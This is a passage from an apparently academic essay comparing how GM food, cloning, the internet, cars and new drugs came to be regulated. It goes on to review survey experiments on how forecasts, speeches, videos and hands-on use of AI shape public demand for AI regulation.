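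In the full model, a government also weighs the profits of firms selling the new product and of firms selling the old one. It tends to regulate strictly when goodwill is low and shoppers have little to gain. The first GM crops fitted that description because they helped farmers control weeds and insects but had no obvious benefit for the people who ate them.

The dates suggest that mad cow disease had less direct effect on European attitudes and rules on GM food than people often assume. Europe has required consent for the release of GM organisms since 1990. In the autumn of 1996, half a year after the British announcement, Eurobarometer found that two-thirds of Britons with a view still supported GM food. Support collapsed over the next three years, as campaigners and newspapers took up the subject. The scandal probably hurt support by leaving officials with little credibility when that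 campaign began.

American regulators had not been disgraced in the same way, but the public trusted them only up to a point. In the 1986 Harris survey, 69 per cent were inclined to believe federal agencies about the risks of an altered organism. If an agency called it safe and a national environmental group disagreed, 63 per cent said they would believe the group and 26 per cent the agency. In 2000 environmental groups found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that the government had approved only for animal feed. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, but Congress did not pass a law in response.

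Institutions widened the gap. A European approval needed the support of a large weighted majority of governments, so a handful of them could halt approvals. In the United States, the products were legal unless the federal government acted, and seed companies and grain exporters had strong reasons to prevent that.

The comparison is evidence that rapid change is not enough to cause strict regulation. GM crops spread much faster in the United States, where they covered about half of the soybean area by 2000, than in Europe, where farmers grew hardly any. If speed were enough, the United States should have had the stricter law. However, Americans did not see the change because food packets did not mention it, so the comparison is a better test of actual speed than of perceived speed. It also suggests that the political conflict helped make GM food visible in Europe, because labels and front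 pages drew attention to products that looked and tasted like any others.

### Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. The advance was sudden and highly visible, and in polls taken within days, about nine in ten Americans said that cloning a human being would be wrong. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in early March, and California outlawed it that autumn. In January 1998, 19 European countries signed a protocol banning it. Japan passed a ban in 2000 and Britain in 2001. Germany had had one since 1990.

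The bans did not depend on visible harm, since cloning Dolly had harmed nobody and no one had tried to clone a person. Few people had anything to lose from the bans, because no company sold human clones and no patients were waiting for them.

The American Congress had more trouble passing a ban, because it would have affected people who could object. In 1996, before the public had heard of Dolly, Congress had passed a budget amendment barring federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Spivak and colleagues found seven bills from the next two years that would have outlawed human cloning altogether. Many did not distinguish between producing a baby and cloning an embryo to obtain stem cells, which researchers hoped to use to treat disease. None of the seven passed, although as many as 17 states eventually adopted bans.

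The birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in England in 1978, was just as startling, but Congress hardly dealt with the technique itself. Spivak and colleagues found 32 bills that mentioned it between 1977 and 1982. Thirty of them were really about abortion and would have defined a human life as beginning at conception. Federal funding for IVF research stopped anyway through an administrative mishap. The rules required approval from an ethics board, but the government let the board lapse.

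### The internet from 1993 to 2001

Ordinary people began to notice the internet after 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the World Wide Web easy to use. Census surveys found that 18 per cent of American households were online in 1997, 26 per cent in 1998, 42 per cent in 2000 and 50 per cent in 2001. The Commerce Department estimated in 1998 that the internet had reached 50 million people in four years, while television had taken 13 years and radio 38. These estimates depend on the starting date chosen for each technology, and television spread through American homes even faster than the internet in the early 1950s. Still, few technologies had entered daily life as quickly as the internet, and everyone who used it had to learn new skills.

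The first political fight over the internet was about pornography. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 for a proposal by Senator James Exon to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. About three weeks later, *Time* published a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on an undergraduate's soon-discredited study. The public was divided. In a poll for *Time* and CNN that summer, 42 per cent wanted the federal government to control sexual content on computer networks as it did in broadcasting, and 48 per cent did not. Senators had moved ahead of public opinion, and few of them wanted to be seen voting no on this issue. This sequence fits poorly with Thierer's theory of "technopanics", which would suggest that the press had frightened the public into demanding the law.

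In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden were worried instead about a New York court's ruling in May 1995 that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a customer's defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. A company that made no effort to remove offensive material would have been safer. Cox and Wyden proposed that the law should not treat online services as the publishers of what their users wrote, and should leave them free to remove what they found objectionable. The House agreed by 420 votes to 4.

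Congress put both ideas into the Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act that Clinton signed in February 1996. In June 1997 the Supreme Court ruled in *Reno v. ACLU* that the ban on indecent material violated the First Amendment, because in protecting children it suppressed speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The Cox–Wyden provision, known as Section 230, survived. Within months a federal appeals court ruled that it protected services even when they had been told about a defamatory post. Congress's first large attempt to restrict the internet had unintentionally given internet companies one of the strongest legal protections that any industry has had.

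Five days after the ruling, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It said the private sector should lead, governments should avoid undue restrictions, and any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and simple. Congress largely followed this approach in 1998. It put a moratorium on new internet taxes and protected online services from liability for customers' copyright violations if they removed the material when asked. It also passed the Child Online Protection Act, another attempt to keep pornography from children, but the courts blocked it before it took effect.

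The one important restriction that lasted was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which required sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It became law four months after the Federal Trade Commission reported on 212 children's websites. The Commission found that 89 per cent collected personal information and fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control over it.

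Adults wanted protection too. Harris asked Americans in 1998 and 2000 what the government should do about personal information on the internet.

| | 1998 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass laws now | 53% | 57% |
| Recommend standards, but not pass laws | 23% | 21% |
| Let groups develop voluntary standards | 19% | 15% |

Internet use grew by more than half between these polls, but demand for a law rose by only four points, an increase that could be due to chance. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress did not pass one, and the following year the FTC's new chairman dropped the request.

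Many people therefore wanted the early internet regulated. A majority wanted privacy laws, and Congress passed two laws against online indecency. The restrictions failed partly because people had chosen to bring the internet into their homes and mostly liked it, so the general wish for rules had little force. The courts also protected online speech, companies that were creating jobs and raising share prices opposed general rules, and neither party wanted to be blamed for spoiling the boom. The children's privacy law avoided most of these obstacles because it affected a small part of the industry, regulated data collection more than speech, and protected children, whom no politician would oppose.

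European policy makes it harder to explain the outcome by American attitudes alone. In 2000, while its governments were blocking GM crops, the European Union adopted a directive that protected online services from liability for material they stored for others, provided that they removed illegal material once they knew of it. It had adopted a general data protection law in 1995. The same governments were strict about food, fairly strict about personal data and lenient about online speech, so general caution towards new technology cannot explain all three policies.

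### The turn against the platforms

Public opinion of the large internet companies worsened after the 2016 American election. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had used it to reach American voters. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019.

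About two-thirds of American adults used Facebook in both 2016 and 2019. People turned against the platforms when the technology was familiar and had nearly stopped spreading in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they react to how fast a technology spreads. Familiarity also did not make them more tolerant, contrary to what one would expect from research on risk perception.

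Demand for regulation did not grow steadily either. Pew found that 51 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of large technology companies in 2018, 47 per cent in 2020, 56 per cent in 2021 and 44 per cent in 2022. Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring social networks to remove illegal posts quickly. The European Union adopted two major laws on online platforms in 2022, and Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023.

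Scandal explains some of these laws better than others. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in 2012 and European Union legislators adopted it in April 2016, so the Cambridge Analytica story, which broke two months before the regulation took effect, did not cause it. California's privacy law of June 2018 owed more to the scandal. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer and the kind of entrepreneur that Wilson described, had paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure to the voters. With public anger high, the legislature passed its own law within about a week so that he would withdraw his measure.

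That law came twenty years after the poll in which a majority of Americans first told Harris that they wanted privacy legislation immediately. People had already noticed the problem and said what they wanted, so slow public awareness cannot explain the delay. The issue was not salient enough to overcome the companies' resistance until a scandal and a rich campaigner changed that in one state. Waiting also made regulation harder, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. When the children's privacy law passed in 1998, Google was a few weeks old and Facebook did not exist. By 2018 both were among the most valuable companies in the world, and billions of people depended on their services.

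Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by the end of 2025. It narrowed Section 230's 1996 protections in 2018, but only for websites that facilitate sex trafficking.

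## Comparing the historical cases

Two older American examples help separate the effect of speed from the effect of harm. Congress passed its first general car safety law in 1966, long after cars had stopped being new and after decades of road deaths. New drugs reached the market quickly in the 1930s and the 1950s, but Congress tightened the drug laws only in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster.

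### Car safety

Cars spread fastest in their first years. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 8,000 registered vehicles and 36 deaths in the United States in 1900, compared with 198,400 vehicles and 751 deaths in 1908. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag rules by a former insurance executive, reports that carmakers and the American Automobile Association lobbied for national regulation in that decade. Congress left the regulation of cars to the states, and the lobbying ended as state laws became more alike.

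The death rate from car crashes peaked in 1937 at 30.8 per 100,000 people, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. In March 1939 Gallup found that 90 per cent of Americans wanted compulsory checks of brakes and headlights, and 74 per cent wanted governors on engines to limit cars to 50 miles an hour. Support was nearly as high among car owners. Congress never required such a governor, and it passed no general law on car design until 1966.

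Buyers seemed less interested in safety than Gallup's respondents. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and customers ordered far more seat belts than the company had planned for, but Chevrolet still outsold Ford. Many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* later called most of the public apathetic about using seat belts. The sales figures gave carmakers a reason to ignore the poll, but they do not prove it wrong, because people can support a rule without choosing to pay for the same protection themselves.

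Most road safety experts blamed drivers for accidents. In the 1950s doctors and engineers began to argue that cars could protect people even when drivers made mistakes, and in 1955 the American Medical Association asked for a national body to regulate car design. Albaum finds no organised popular movement behind the doctors and engineers.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on road safety in March 1965. That November a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed carmakers for dangerous designs. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), the book became a bestseller because of General Motors, which had hired private detectives to look into Nader's politics, friends and sex life. Reporters found out, and in March 1966 the head of the company apologised at a televised hearing. The Senate passed the car safety bill 76 to 0 and the House passed it 317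 to 0.

President Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals a week before General Motors admitted the investigation, and the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) traces the Senate bill directly to Ribicoff's hearings, so the scandal did not create the bill. It probably made the law stronger, since Congress toughened Johnson's version. The roads had not suddenly become more dangerous either. About 49,000 people died on them in 1965, or roughly 25 per 100,000 residents, a lower rate than in 1937.

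### Drug laws

Until 1938, American companies could sell a drug without testing it for safety. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new treatment for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance before selling it. More than 100 people died, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Officials could seize the remaining stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

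A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933. Congress now added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) credits "public outcry" with pushing the bill through.

Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill, gives a different account in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He thought that some new law had been likely all along and that the public knew little or nothing about the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. People could have been horrified by the deaths without knowing that Congress was considering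 a remedy, so both accounts may be partly right. The deaths clearly changed the law's contents, but there is less evidence that public demand did.

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also recommended for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Few were in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval by asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Senator Estes Kefauver told the press about thalidomide in July 1962 to revive his drug bill, which was losing momentum. Congress passed the bill that autumn. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective, in addition to proving that it was safe. This went well beyond the problem thalidomide had exposed, since the drug was an effective sedative and the new requirement would not have stopped it.

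In all three cases, legislators were already working on a law when the disaster or scandal broke, which fits Kingdon's account of how problems and ready-made solutions come together. When the two did not come together, harm could lead to little change. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people a few years before the elixir, and Congress had not acted.

### The cases in one table

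The entries in the table follow these rules:

- **Fast change** is "yes" if the public first saw the technology, or its use at least doubled, in the ten years before the law. If there is no law, the ten years begin when the public became aware of the technology.
- **Harm** is "yes" if the technology had already killed or injured people, including in war. Feared harm does not count.
- **Poll support** gives the nearest available figure for wanting the technology controlled. A dash means that the entry rests on no poll.
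- **First binding law** means a new national law, European law or treaty that limits what people may do with the technology and that the courts left standing. State and local laws do not count, and neither do conditions attached to government funding.
- **Years to law** starts from the year in brackets, when news coverage or use had made the technology widely known. Medicines were already familiar, so for drugs it starts from the news of each disaster.
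- **Who pushed** names the most active supporters of the law, or of the bills that failed.

| Case | Fast change | Harm | Poll support for control | First binding law | Years to law | Who pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, US | Yes | Yes | Majority for international control (1946) | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 (1945) | Scientists, senators, the army |
| Bomb tests | Yes | Yes | About 65% for a mutual ban (1955–56) | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 9 (1954) | Presidents, peace campaigners |
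| Spaceflight | Yes | No | — | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 10 (1957) | Diplomats |
| Recombinant DNA, US | Yes | No | 31% for more control of science and technology (1976) | None | — (1975) | Senator Kennedy, critics of the research |
| GM food, EU | No | No | — | Directive of 1990 | −6 (1996) | Member states |
| GM food, US | No | No | 93% for labels (2001) | Disclosure law, 2016 | 16 (2000) | Consumer groups, then food companies facing state rules |
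| Human cloning, Europe | Yes | No | — | Protocol of 1998 | 1 (1997) | Governments |
| Human cloning, US | Yes | No | About 90% thought it wrong (1997) | None | — (1997) | Members of Congress |
| Internet, US | Yes | Disputed | 53% for privacy laws now (1998) | Children's privacy law, 1998 | 3 (1995) | Federal Trade Commission |
| Cars, US | No | Yes | 74% for speed governors (1939) | Car safety law, 1966 | 58 (1908) | Doctors, Ribicoff, Nader |
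| New drugs, US | Yes | Yes | — | Drug law, 1938 | 1 (1937) | FDA, Senator Copeland |
| Thalidomide, US | Yes | Yes | — | Drug amendments, 1962 | Under 1 (1962) | Kefauver |

Nuclear power has no row because the 1946 act covered reactors before anyone had built a commercial one.

The number of years before a law passed depends heavily on the starting date. The car safety law came 58 years after 1908, 27 years after Gallup's poll and less than one year after Nader's book. The drug laws look fast partly because their count begins with a disaster. If it began in 1933, when a bestselling exposé made the weaknesses of the old drug law better known, the first new law would have taken five years.

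The choice of country also matters. Guitton and colleagues point out that in 1865 Britain required a person with a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle. A row for British cars would show a law passed before most people had seen a car.

### Was speed ever sufficient, or necessary?

Under these criteria, rapid change was not enough to bring regulation, because recombinant DNA and human cloning changed quickly and Congress passed no law on either. Both entries depend on leaving out state laws and conditions on federal funding. If those counted, both technologies would have had rules within about a year, and every fast-changing technology in the table would have had some regulation. That would only weakly support the speed explanation, because a single rule anywhere is enough for a technology to count as regulated. The internet counts because of a law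 on children's data, although Congress had just protected the industry from most liability for what users posted. The contrast between American and European rules on GM food is stronger evidence against the speed explanation.

Rapid technological change was not necessary for regulation either. Congress regulated car design when cars were already a mature technology. That law could be a response to the growth in car use in the first decade of the 1900s only if we assumed a lag of nearly sixty years, chosen after the fact. The European directive on GM organisms came years before shoppers had seen GM food.

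Harm explains somewhat more. All five technologies that had hurt people were eventually covered by a law, though cars only after a long delay (see the car row), but so were five of the seven that had not. How concentrated the deaths were seems to have mattered more than how many there were. About a hundred deaths from one product within two months led Congress to rewrite the rules for new drugs, while some 32,000 road deaths in 1938, spread across the country and the year, led to no federal law on car design.

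The drug cases suggest that the speed of change contributed to regulation indirectly. A Massengill salesman reported demand for a liquid drug in June 1937, and the company began shipping one in early September without testing it for toxicity. The head of the FDA complained that manufacturers were bringing out new and relatively untried preparations almost daily. Rapid change made an accident more likely, and when one happened, it led to a change in the law. Regulation could come about this way whether or not ordinary people had noticed the pace of change beforehand.

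### Technologies that nobody remembers

The table includes only technologies that became famous, often because governments regulated them. This kind of selection encourages the view, which *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes as common among scholars, that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Anyone who starts with a law and looks back for a disaster will usually find one, but will miss the disasters that led to no law.

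Seven of the table's nine fast-changing technologies had a law, as did all three of the others, so fast change seems to make regulation less likely. The missing cases could reverse this pattern. The second and third rows below add made-up numbers of forgotten technologies that no one regulated.

| Cases included | Fast-changing, with a law | Others, with a law |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the table | 7 of 9 (78%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
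| Plus 20 forgotten fast ones and 20 forgotten others | 7 of 29 (24%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Plus 40 forgotten fast ones and 10 forgotten others | 7 of 49 (14%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

Fast change appears to encourage regulation in the second row and discourage it in the third. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the table cannot show how often fast change leads to regulation. It can still provide counterexamples, because a single car safety law refutes the claim that regulation requires recent rapid change, no matter how the case was chosen.

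Having only five cases would be a problem even without this bias. If technologies that had hurt people each had only a 55 per cent chance of being regulated, all five would be regulated about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). All five cases could therefore have ended in regulation even if harm leads to law only slightly more often than not. The cases also influenced one another, since the same governments negotiated both treaties and the two drug laws amended the same body of rules.

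The poll column is the weakest. Several entries have no figure, and others come from questions about something broader than the law. Gallup designed its samples in the 1930s to resemble voters, so they included too few women, poor people and Black Southerners. The 1939 results are good evidence that many people wanted strict rules for cars, but not good evidence of the exact share.

### General models and the timing of law

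Guitton and colleagues try to compare four technologies that became political (aviation, GM organisms, online disinformation and AI) with one that did not, the supermarket self-checkout. In their five-phase model, distrust helps to move a technology from public awareness to politicisation. Self-checkouts could encourage theft or let children buy alcohol, and the European Union had the power to regulate them, but Guitton and colleagues found no calls for EU regulation. They conclude that shoppers did not distrust the machines, mainly because use and satisfaction had grown, although one article they cite is titled "The unpopular rise of self-checkouts".

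They do not claim that distrust is enough by itself. They compare it to a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit needs something flammable nearby, and a match could have started a fire instead. Similarly, distrust might politicise a technology only when people also fear for their jobs, and other combinations of conditions might do so without distrust. This is plausible but hard to test, because a distrusted technology that stays out of politics may have lacked some other condition, and a trusted one that enters politics may have had another cause.

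Distrust can also lead an industry to ask for regulation. In the early 1920s many Americans were afraid to fly and financiers were reluctant to invest, so the aviation industry lobbied for federal rules, which Congress passed in 1926.

The model gives the order of the phases but not their length. Guitton and colleagues accept that the step from politicisation to law can take a long time, and say that delay should not count as evidence that regulation is not happening. The order does not always hold either. Atomic energy never had a laissez-faire phase, and Europe regulated GM organisms before most people were aware of them.

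Hochman and colleagues try to explain how strict rules are, not when they arrive. In their model, a government chooses a level of restriction between 0 (none) and 1 (a ban). The firm with the old technology usually gains when the government restricts its rival. Restrictions only add to the newer firm's costs, so the model does not easily explain why early carmakers and the aviation industry asked for them.

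The model could in principle predict timing, because public goodwill towards the technology changes gradually. In the simplified version used earlier for GM food, goodwill at time t is

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*)e^(−(m + δ)t),

where G₀ is its starting level, G* is the level at which it settles, and m (good news) and δ (forgetting) are as before. Suppose again that δ is 0.1 and that a scandal cuts m from 0.3 to 0.1, so that goodwill starts to fall from 0.75 towards 0.5. If the government acts once goodwill reaches 0.6, it will act after ln(2.5)/0.2, or about 4.6 periods. That is more than four and a half years if each period is a year, but only 14 months if each is a quarter. If the government waits until goodwill falls below 0.5, it will never act. Hochman and colleagues do not estimate these values from data, so their model cannot yet put a date on a law.

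## Experiments that make AI progress more visible

The historical cases cannot show what the public would have wanted if the same technology had changed more slowly or out of sight. Survey experiments can test this on a small scale, because they randomly assign who hears or sees something about AI before answering. An ordinary poll may find that people who worry about AI also want it regulated, but it cannot show whether the worry causes them to want regulation or a general distrust of large companies causes both.

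In some of these experiments, people read a forecast or a politician's speech about AI progress and have to decide whether to believe it. In others, they watch a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do a piece of work. They can then judge the result directly, though one good result does not show how often the model fails.

### Dates for the arrival of job-threatening AI

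Experimenters can change the date of a forecast without changing the harm it predicts, so varying the date is the cleanest test of whether speed matters. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts thought advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of jobs, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast was dated 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date.

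Reading a forecast with a nearer date generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), according to the study's abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

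The size of the sample limits how much one can conclude from "no difference". If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) ≈ 0.056,

or 5.6 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points in support for limiting automation, but probably not a shift of ten.

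Of the individual forecasts, only the one for 2060 raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, which is surprising if people worry more about nearer changes. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers found the 2060 forecast more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. As a hypothetical example, suppose that believing the 2026 forecast raises a person's worry by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and believing the 2060 forecast raises it by 4. If 15 per cent of readers believe the first and 60 per cent believe the second, average worry rises by 1.5 points in the 2026 group and 2.4 points in the 2060 group. The 2026 forecast would have the larger effect if more than 24 per cent of readers believed it.

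Menon and Zhang did not test this explanation. The 2060 group's result may also have reached statistical significance by chance, while the other two groups' results just missed it.

If credibility is the right explanation, the result for worry may already be out of date. AI has become far more capable since March 2024, so people probably find a forecast of a few years easier to believe now. In March 2026, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues asked American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20 per cent (*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, 2026). They had not asked all workers this question before, so the figure can't show a rise, but many workers clearly take a short timeline seriously.

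The result for policy looks more reliable. The forecasts as a group made people more concerned, so readers must have believed them to some extent, but support for new policies did not change. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that Zhang also found this in a series of studies published in 2022, in which information about the risks of automation changed people's beliefs about those risks but not their policy preferences. Repeating the 2024 experiment with dates that people now find believable might therefore show more concern but still no change in support for new policies.

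### Stories about lost jobs

A politician's speech gives people both a prediction and a reason for government to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested fictitious speeches on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. An optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. A pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. The control group read nothing.

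Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
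| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted intervention from 64 per cent in the control group to about 71 per cent. The effect differed widely between countries. It was 10.8 percentage points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but only 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance.

The wish for intervention did not lead to a clear demand for any particular law. Respondents could choose any number of nine policies. All three speeches slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Since even the optimistic speech had this effect, the cause is probably that people had just been thinking about AI. The exception was taxing robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech supported significantly more than readers of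 the optimistic speech did.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced speeches did have this effect, but the pessimistic speech had no detectable effect on petitions. The drop came mainly from the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each cut willingness to sign by about 5 points. The declines in Germany and Italy were smaller and not statistically significant. A fairer conclusion is that a warning about AI persuades more people that politicians should act, but doesn't persuade more people to act themselves. About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, and around 3 per cent did.

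The effect on policy preferences also faded. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found no differences between the groups. A sample of that size could have missed a small remaining effect, but the results show no sign of one. Since the speech, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had heard many other political messages.

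The experiment may overstate a speech's effect, because respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read, and few voters study a speech that closely. The effects were about twice as large among the more careful readers.

The pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses chiefly among people who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. In an experiment from before ChatGPT, Golin and Rauh told workers the probability that automation would eliminate jobs in their own occupations. This changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred and made them more likely to say they would join a union. Similarly, most of the effect came from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought.

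Information can also be reassuring. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most American and German respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Concern fell among a randomly chosen group who were given scientific findings about the likely effects. Here too, the response depended on people's prior beliefs.

These results suggest that news about AI changes opinion to the extent that it is worse or better than people expected. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, 66 per cent already thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. Most of these people learn nothing new from further warnings, so each warning should have less effect as the public becomes more pessimistic.

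### Whose job the story is about

A story about lost jobs might make people want regulation because they fear for their own jobs or because they care about other people's. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tried to separate these motives. Some respondents read about how technology would affect people in routine jobs, some read about its effects on white-collar jobs that depend on thinking, and a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected both kinds of news to raise support for regulation, most of all among people who read about their own kind of work.

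The news had only a modest effect on average, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the AI stories, and in the way Heinrich and Witko had predicted. Perhaps they found the stories easier to believe or recognised their own work in them. In the long-running polls on whether science makes life change "too fast", by contrast, people who knew more science complained less about the pace. The experiment's result suggests that teaching people about AI could increase their demand for regulation. However, Battiston and colleagues found that the effects of their speeches did not depend significantly on how much people knew about AI, so the importance of knowledge is uncertain.

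Battiston and colleagues also found that none of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. The readers of the pessimistic speech who came to want intervention were apparently thinking about society as a whole, a motive political scientists call *sociotropic*, as opposed to self-interested. If demand for regulating AI is mostly sociotropic, a forecast based on which occupations are most exposed to AI will miss most of it, as Kuo and Gallego's survey of five European countries also suggested.

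### Watching a machine do the work

*What If You See It?*, an unpublished 2025 study by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig, showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for classic redistribution. They discuss the videos as a threat to the viewer's own job, which implies that support for restriction rose, but they do not give the size of the effect.

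This experiment comes closest to the idea that visible change makes people want regulation. Each worker could judge the task without having to trust an expert's predicted date or a politician's motives. The response also makes sense, because someone who has just watched a machine do the main part of their job can see why slowing its adoption might help, while more generous benefits only help once the job has gone.

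An earlier experiment in Spain produced the same pattern without a video. According to Haslberger and colleagues, Gallego and three co-authors reported in 2022 that telling people about technological risks raised their support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those it harmed. Watching a demonstration may therefore matter less than seeing the technology as a competitor. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to show one group the performance and give another group a written description of it.

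A video made for an experiment usually shows an AI model succeeding. People also see models make mistakes in daily life, so the video probably gives a stronger impression of progress than everyday experience does.

### Using AI

Most people who have encountered AI have used it themselves, and using it can make them less keen on restricting it. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. They gave everyone three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex text. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

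Those who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs within five years, either to a machine or to someone better at using one.

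The average for that last fear hides opposite results for women and men. Among women, 13 per cent of those without ChatGPT expected to lose their jobs to someone with better technological skills, compared with 7 per cent of those with it. Among men, the shares were 8 and 10 per cent. These percentages represent few people, but they are a reason not to assume that using ChatGPT affects everyone in the same way.

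People who used ChatGPT did want more help for workers, especially government-funded retraining. The working paper also found weaker evidence of greater support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. The later version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), emphasises "activating" policies, which help people stay in work or return to it. It proposes a sociotropic explanation, in which people who find AI useful expect to do well out of it themselves but think that others may not.

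The workers in Anelli and colleagues' study responded in almost the opposite way. Their support for restriction changed, but their support for redistribution did not. Differences between the samples may explain part of this. Everyone in the British study had already signed up for ChatGPT, although 23 per cent never used it and only 30 per cent used it every week. The technology had also improved by the time of the later study. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the British results reflect AI as it was in mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as it becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

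An experiment in February 2023 compared the effect of being managed by an algorithm with that of reading about AI. It took place on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 1,502 American workers completed it. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a better-paid or a worse-paid job. Both jobs involved the same work, rating the tone of expert comments. The comments were mostly favourable to AI for some workers, mostly unfavourable for others, and about fashion for the rest.

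Several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the workers said whether governments should use algorithms instead of officials to decide matters such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. Having had an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their answers, even among those it had assigned to the worse-paid job. Those workers had noticed the algorithm, though, because they were less satisfied and put in less effort than those with a human boss. Reading favourable comments about AI did increase support for using algorithms in government, even among people whose earlier beliefs the comments contradicted.

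The workers seem to have treated their own experience as a private matter with no bearing on policy, whereas the comments were explicitly about society. The survey questions were about the government's own use of AI, and someone could oppose algorithmic parole decisions without wanting new rules for companies. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that daily contact with AI, good or bad, will by itself lead people to form a political opinion.

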